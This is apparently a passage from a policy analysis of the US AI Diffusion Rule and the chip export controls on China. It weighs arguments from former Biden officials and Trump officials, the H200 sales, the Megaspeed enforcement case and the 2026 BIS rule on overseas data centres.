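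Trump's officials turned the fourth reason into an argument against the rule. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, complained that it blocked the spread of American technology. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, said in an interview reported in TTNews' *Trump Team Resists Nvidia, Upholds AI Export Curbs to China* that the rule had created "GPU haves and GPU have-nots". He wanted the rest of the world to use American technology, from chips to models. Sullivan says he wants that too. When Krishnan defended the Gulf deals, he stressed that American companies would run most of the chips and that the agreements would contain safeguards against diversion. The Diffusion Rule also relied on both, so the remaining disagreement was over how many chips to sell.

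Harithas had a different objection, about how governments would behave over ten years or more. He thought the capped countries would publicly accept the rule and use up their allowances rather than defect to China. Meanwhile they would quietly look for ways to depend less on America, perhaps by designing modest chips of their own and building on open models, of which China was becoming the main supplier. Defenders of the rule replied that few of these countries had ever been serious contenders in AI. Harithas answered that telling a country "you are not allowed to try" is very different from telling it "you were never going to win anyway".

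In his conversation with Labenz, Sullivan replied to this kind of argument that most countries are "pretty unsentimental" and choose whatever works best. He had heard foreign governments say they liked American technology "because it's damn good", and he believed that if the United States stayed ahead, its influence would follow. This is plausible for a company choosing a cloud provider, but less so for a government that fears losing access altogether, and the order against Anthropic gave governments a reason for that fear. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) reports that 46 countries were putting public money into some 135 projects to build AI they would control themselves. Many of these projects began before the order, and their motives included security of supply and competitiveness as well as distrust of America.

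### Whether buyers could turn to China

Much of this dispute depends on whether a buyer who reached the cap could have bought Chinese chips instead. If so, the rule would have sent customers to Huawei without protecting anything. If not, Washington could have set almost any terms it liked, at least for a few years.

In early 2025 the evidence favoured Biden's officials, who reasoned that a country still smuggling in foreign chips would not export many of its own. Chhabra's view that hardware is the one thing China lacks leads to the same conclusion. Harithas, who opposed much of the rule, put Huawei one to two generations behind Nvidia. Huawei's Ascend 910B chip performed 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's newest. SemiAnalysis expected China to make 1.8 million Ascend chips by the end of 2025, while American laboratories and cloud companies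 would have 14.3 million AI chips installed in the United States alone. Carnegie's analysts found no sign that Huawei had built a data centre with its own advanced AI chips outside China.

The evidence for 2026 is less direct. McGuire's account implies that Chinese companies were seeking Nvidia chips through foreign subsidiaries that spring. If so, Chinese factories were still not meeting demand at home. In November BIS still thought it worth restricting Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. This evidence only concerns Chinese demand, and a government that wants influence may export some chips even during a shortage. McGuire, who helped design the controls and has a stake in their reputation, told Schneider that America's allies had no real alternative.

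A company in Jakarta can use Chinese AI without Chinese chips by downloading an open Chinese model and running it on Nvidia hardware. Sullivan called China's offer of free or very cheap AI a "meaningful" bid for influence and accepted that countries would prefer it if the quality were about equal. A cap on chips gives a country one more reason to want models that need less computing power. The officials made the stronger case on chips, but Harithas's warning about open models is harder to answer.

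### Keeping the rule but changing it

Several of the rule's supporters wanted to amend it. In May 2025, Carnegie's analysts proposed moving Israel, Switzerland and the whole European Union into the favoured group, giving India a higher cap, and telling other governments plainly how they could earn promotion. They also wanted to lower the small-order exemption from about 1,700 H100s to 300, then double it every year for three years to reach 2,400. They worried that a smuggler could set up several shell companies and place an order through each. The original rule was stricter with large buyers than with small ones, even though large buyers are easier to watch and cheating was easiest through small orders.

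Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a summary of the company's submission to Commerce that April, makes the same point about small orders, each worth up to about $40 million. It mentions smugglers who hid processors in a false pregnancy bump and packed others with live lobsters. Anthropic wanted to keep the rule, let Tier 2 countries with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements with Washington, and give BIS more money for enforcement. The company's position does not show what Chhabra himself thought of the caps. Harithas suggested an intermediate "Tier 2A" for countries with large investments at risk, and a yearly review of the limits so that the capped countries would not steadily fall further behind.

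The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that fears AI could cause a catastrophe, supported the framework for a reason that Sullivan did not share. Its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) linked export controls to a coordinated pause in dangerous AI development. Governments cannot check that everyone has stopped training large models unless they know where the large clusters are. Licences and reports from approved data centres would have given Washington much of that information. The aim of compute governance in this broader sense is to be able to slow everyone down, including American companies.

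Sullivan wanted the controls to keep America ahead. He favours talks with China on the risks of AI and compares such talks to arms control, but he told Labenz he doubts any grand bargain could end the competition. MIRI also warned about progress in algorithms, which lets developers train a better model with the same chips. Countries could therefore have trained more capable models every year without exceeding a cap fixed in 2025.

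## How they have argued since leaving office, and what the evidence shows

Sullivan is now a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School and, according to PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026), teaches a course on geopolitics in the age of AI. Buchanan works at SAIS, Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies, and told ChinaTalk that he also advises Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity companies. Chhabra is Anthropic's head of national security policy and a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford.

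The ties to Anthropic matter because the company competes with Chinese developers and benefits from a policy that keeps chips from them. Chhabra answers that Anthropic also gives up sales. In September 2025 it cut off majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operate, because some were using subsidiaries in third countries to reach its models. This also protected Anthropic by making its models harder to distill. Three months later Chhabra asked Congress to consider similar restrictions for the whole industry, which would have made Anthropic's competitors give up customers that Anthropic had already turned away.

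Buchanan published his argument about compute in 2020, before Anthropic existed, and Chhabra worked on the 2022 controls as an official, so money does not explain where their views came from. All three men also have a record to defend, and Nvidia, on the other side, has a great deal of money at stake.

### The China controls, not the quotas

Since leaving office, the three have argued mainly for the China chip controls and hardly at all for the Diffusion Rule's quotas. Chhabra (2025) never mentions the rule in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, a statement to a Senate subcommittee.

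Sullivan has come closest to defending the rule. Speaking about the Gulf to The Cognitive Revolution, he said "I support a limit on how many chips we sell", and he did not want the leading training runs to take place there "or in a lot of other countries too". He was arguing for some ceiling on sales outside the United States, which is not a defence of the three tiers, the 50,000-chip cap or any other number in the rule.

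Some of what he has said since is hard to reconcile with the quotas. In a March 2026 interview with The Wire China, he described the policy as a ban on selling China a small number of chips, and said the United States was not trying to deprive "China or any other country" of commercial technologies. The Diffusion Rule would have rationed those same chips in about 150 countries. He was answering a question about China, so he may not have had the rule in mind.

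In his Senate statement, Chhabra repeated that China lagged only in compute. In 2024 China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, over ten times what the United States added. He therefore asked Congress to keep chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 from China, to get allies to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment, and to stop Chinese companies from renting chips or using frontier models remotely. He also proposed voluntary standards for trusted AI, to be agreed with allies. Chhabra, who had coordinated the Biden administration's technology policy, said the administration had not acted decisively or rapidly enough.

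His main example of the danger supports only part of this programme. In September 2025 Anthropic caught hackers using its coding tool against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. But they were using an American model, so a ban on chip sales would not have stopped them. The case better supports controlling who can use the models.

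### DeepSeek and the size of the gap

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, and critics concluded that the chip controls had failed. Sullivan and Chhabra drew the opposite conclusion. In *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, a January 2026 interview in The Verge, Sullivan said Beijing had promoted the release to persuade the West that the controls were futile. He pointed out that DeepSeek's own chief executive had repeatedly named chips as the company's main constraint. Chhabra told ChinaTalk he thought the race would be much tighter if China had the chips to go with its engineers and electricity.

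The chief executive's remark is fairly good evidence that the shortage hurt DeepSeek, because it contradicts the message Sullivan says Beijing wanted to send. But American developers also want more compute than they have, so the remark doesn't show how much the shortage hurt.

On the White House call in January 2025, the unnamed official estimated that American models were six to 18 months ahead. In December 2025, Chhabra gave no figure but described Chinese laboratories as "right on our heels".

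The gap in hardware looks much larger, though the best figures for it also date from 2025. Chhabra told the Senate that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that companies likely made a hundred times as many of them. He cited June 2025 testimony to Congress by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler. SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2025 gives a ratio of only eight to one. Chhabra's figure concerns production, while SemiAnalysis's compares chips installed with chips made, but that mismatch hardly explains such a large difference, and a hundred is probably at the high end. If American chips were also four times as good on average, even eight to one would mean about 30 times as much computing power. Neither figure includes the American chips that Chinese companies own or rent.

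The lag is surprisingly small given the large gap in hardware. Suppose the leading developers quadruple their compute each year and compute alone determines how good a model is. A country with a thirtieth of the compute would then be about two and a half years behind (4^2.5 = 32). Even the official's highest estimate was only 18 months, so something other than compute was probably reducing the lag.

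A Chinese company can keep its lag small in several ways. It can put most of its chips into one training run and leave few for serving customers, a shortage that benchmark scores do not measure. It can distill American models, as Chhabra says Chinese laboratories do. It can also rent Nvidia chips abroad or find more efficient methods. Chips still matter, because a company with better methods could do even more with more chips. A small lag therefore does not show how much the controls achieved.

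The same reasoning should trouble the controls' supporters. They can say that a small lag would have vanished without the controls and that a large one shows the controls worked, so they need evidence other than the size of the lag. Sullivan partly accepts this. He told The Wire China that the controls had given America a huge advantage in compute, but that whether this would become a lasting advantage in AI was a story "yet to be fully written".

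Events in 2027 may provide a partial test. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips and new limits on distillation could widen the gap through 2027. If the gap does widen, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

### The H20 and the H200

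In April 2025, Trump's officials stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit within the American limits. They allowed the sales again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for denying China advanced compute. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that his main concern about the plan was that the H20 decision did not match it.

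On 2 December 2025 Chhabra urged the administration to keep the H200, a much stronger chip, from China. He said that relaxing the controls might come to look as foolish as admitting China to the World Trade Organization. Within weeks Trump had approved sales, with the government taking a 25% cut. Sullivan told The Verge that this was "a gift to China", whose main constraint was chips, "not power, not money, not talent". He said China could train better models, and companies such as Alibaba and Tencent could fill data centres abroad with American chips and serve Chinese models to the rest of the world.

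The administration has defended the sales mainly by pointing to their conditions. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) quotes a BIS spokesperson on a January 2026 rule under which the bureau considers applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the seller meets extra security requirements. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". Trump and David Sacks also want the world to run on American technology, which a Chinese company that buys Nvidia chips is in one sense doing. Sullivan and Chhabra reply that the chip is only one layer, and that if the models and applications running on it are Chinese, China gains the influence the administration wants for America.

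The approved sales were large, though they may not all have gone through. A House committee found that by 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. An H200 has the same top calculating speed as an H100 but more memory, so the approvals came to more than 17 times the cap that the Diffusion Rule had set for a country such as Poland or India. Alibaba's share alone, 75,000 chips, was larger than that cap. The Pentagon has said that Alibaba has ties to the Chinese military.

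If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have provided as much computing power as two to three million of Huawei's Ascend 910Bs, more than SemiAnalysis expected China to make by the end of 2025. That would have supported Sullivan's claim that the decision filled China's main gap. But Nvidia described its shipments as "limited" and said in November 2026 that it had stopped them.

Sullivan admits that he did not see the reversal coming. In 2022 he gathered officials from across the government to plan for how an AI race with China might go, and in every scenario they assumed that the export controls would stay. He believed they would because Trump's first administration had begun the policy. "Maybe that was a failure of imagination on my part," he told The Verge. Buchanan later made a similar mistake. He told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that a bipartisan consensus was forming that even lobbying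 had not overcome, but by January Nvidia had permission to sell the H200 to China.

Sullivan told The Wire China that the Biden administration had kept the controls narrow partly to show restraint, and that China had retaliated mildly as a result. In his view, Trump's 145% tariffs then provoked a much heavier response, including restrictions on rare earths, and Trump backed down. But Sullivan also conceded that his own administration "didn't get the job done" on building rare-earth processing outside China. That failure left the controls vulnerable, because China could use rare earths to put pressure on the next administration.

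### Self-sufficiency and Nvidia's sales

Chhabra expects China to replace American chips whether or not it can buy them. Critics usually object that a ban speeds this up by sending Nvidia's customers to Huawei. The Chinese analysts in Tao's article say that demand for affordable AI could speed up the move to domestic chips, but that tighter controls could also partly limit access to advanced computing power. The second point is more telling because a state newspaper has little reason to publicize it.

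Chhabra's best answer is the one he gave the Senate, that China struggles to make advanced chips in large numbers without the right machines. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it is barred from selling them to China. Extra orders do little for a factory that cannot raise its output, although the income may pay for research that helps it later. This is why he calls the equipment controls America's most durable leverage.

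Supporters of sales also hope that Chinese developers will stay with Nvidia because their programs depend on CUDA, its software platform. Ahmed (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*, reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued to House committees for keeping CUDA relevant and for open-weight AI. On ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider had challenged the idea that CUDA would keep developers with Nvidia, noting that Anthropic was already training models on Amazon's chips and Google on its own. Chhabra agreed that if companies could leave CUDA for commercial reasons alone, a determined state probably could too.

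Sullivan responds to concerns about lost revenue by pointing to Nvidia's growth. The company warned in 2022 that the controls would cost it a lot of money. Sullivan recalls that its market value was then below $400 billion, and three years later it was several trillion. This shows that the controls did not ruin Nvidia, but it might have grown even more with Chinese customers. When Sullivan and Chhabra discuss DeepSeek, they insist on comparing what happened with what would have happened without the controls.

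Sullivan's better argument is that demand elsewhere is strong. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes to other buyers, it loses little by not selling to China. He grants that Nvidia has reason to worry about the future, because Google and Amazon now make competing chips and its largest customers may need it less. But he thinks China would eventually push Nvidia out anyway, as he says it does with foreign companies once it has mastered their technology. He cites Tesla's experience with electric cars as an example.

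### Enforcement and the Megaspeed case

Buchanan said the best argument against the controls is that enforcement is weak, because BIS has too little money and Chinese companies can buy through subsidiaries. He thinks the government should still try, but says he would have strengthened enforcement and acted sooner on memory and chipmaking tools. To illustrate the harm from the delay, Schneider told him that BIS would restrict one Chinese chip factory but not another across the street, and that exports of chipmaking equipment doubled after the controls began. Chhabra told the Senate that the Biden administration's agreements with allies had come too late to prevent stockpiling.

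The most prominent enforcement case of 2026 involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and rents computing power to Chinese customers. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) says the Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating the company in 2024. AFP's *Megaspeed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Huang resigned from Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and the government barred Megaspeed from buying advanced AI chips. Huang was back in charge by 23 November, when Smith, Detrow and Jarenwattananon interviewed Buchanan about what Huang's return meant for chip exports (*Ex-White House AI advisor weighs in on national security*, 2026).

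Megaspeed rents chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, which the export controls did not then cover. Moving the chips themselves to China would be illegal, and Singapore has investigated whether servers declared for Malaysia went somewhere else. Malaysia has opened its own inquiry. Megaspeed denies that its chips reached China, according to Croucher's *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (2026). The White House had not settled the matter by the end of November. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett promised tighter controls only if investigators confirmed that advanced chips had reached China, according to Bloomberg's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026).

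About two years passed between the start of the investigation and the ban, a delay that supports the critics of enforcement even without proof of smuggling. The Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Bessent accused Commerce of acting late, and that Trump suggested Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Buchanan's remedy, more money and staff for BIS, would not have helped if the hesitation was for diplomatic reasons.

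### The 2026 rule and the bills in Congress

The rule that BIS announced on 16 November 2026 requires data centres abroad to identify their end users if they serve companies from China, Russia, Iran and certain other countries. It also restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing power to those companies. Chhabra had asked for action on this kind of remote access a year earlier.

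The new rule shares one of the Diffusion Rule's aims, stopping China from getting compute through third countries, but sets no country quotas. Instead, it requires extra licences for five former Tier 2 countries, including Singapore, because of the risk of diversion. It is also less predictable for buyers. The commerce secretary has wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards (Wang, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, 2026), whereas the Diffusion Rule published its limits in advance. Singapore responded within a day by asking for "trusted access" to the chips, according to AFP's *Singapore seeks 'trusted access' to AI chips after new U.S. curbs* (2026).

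Congress may go further. By mid-November the House had passed a bill from Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. Senators had proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China, having Commerce track chips after export, and compelling allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on equipment. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, expects legislation on chip exports to find bipartisan support in the Congress that meets in January 2027. These proposals would tighten the chip controls on China but would not bring back quotas for the rest of the world.
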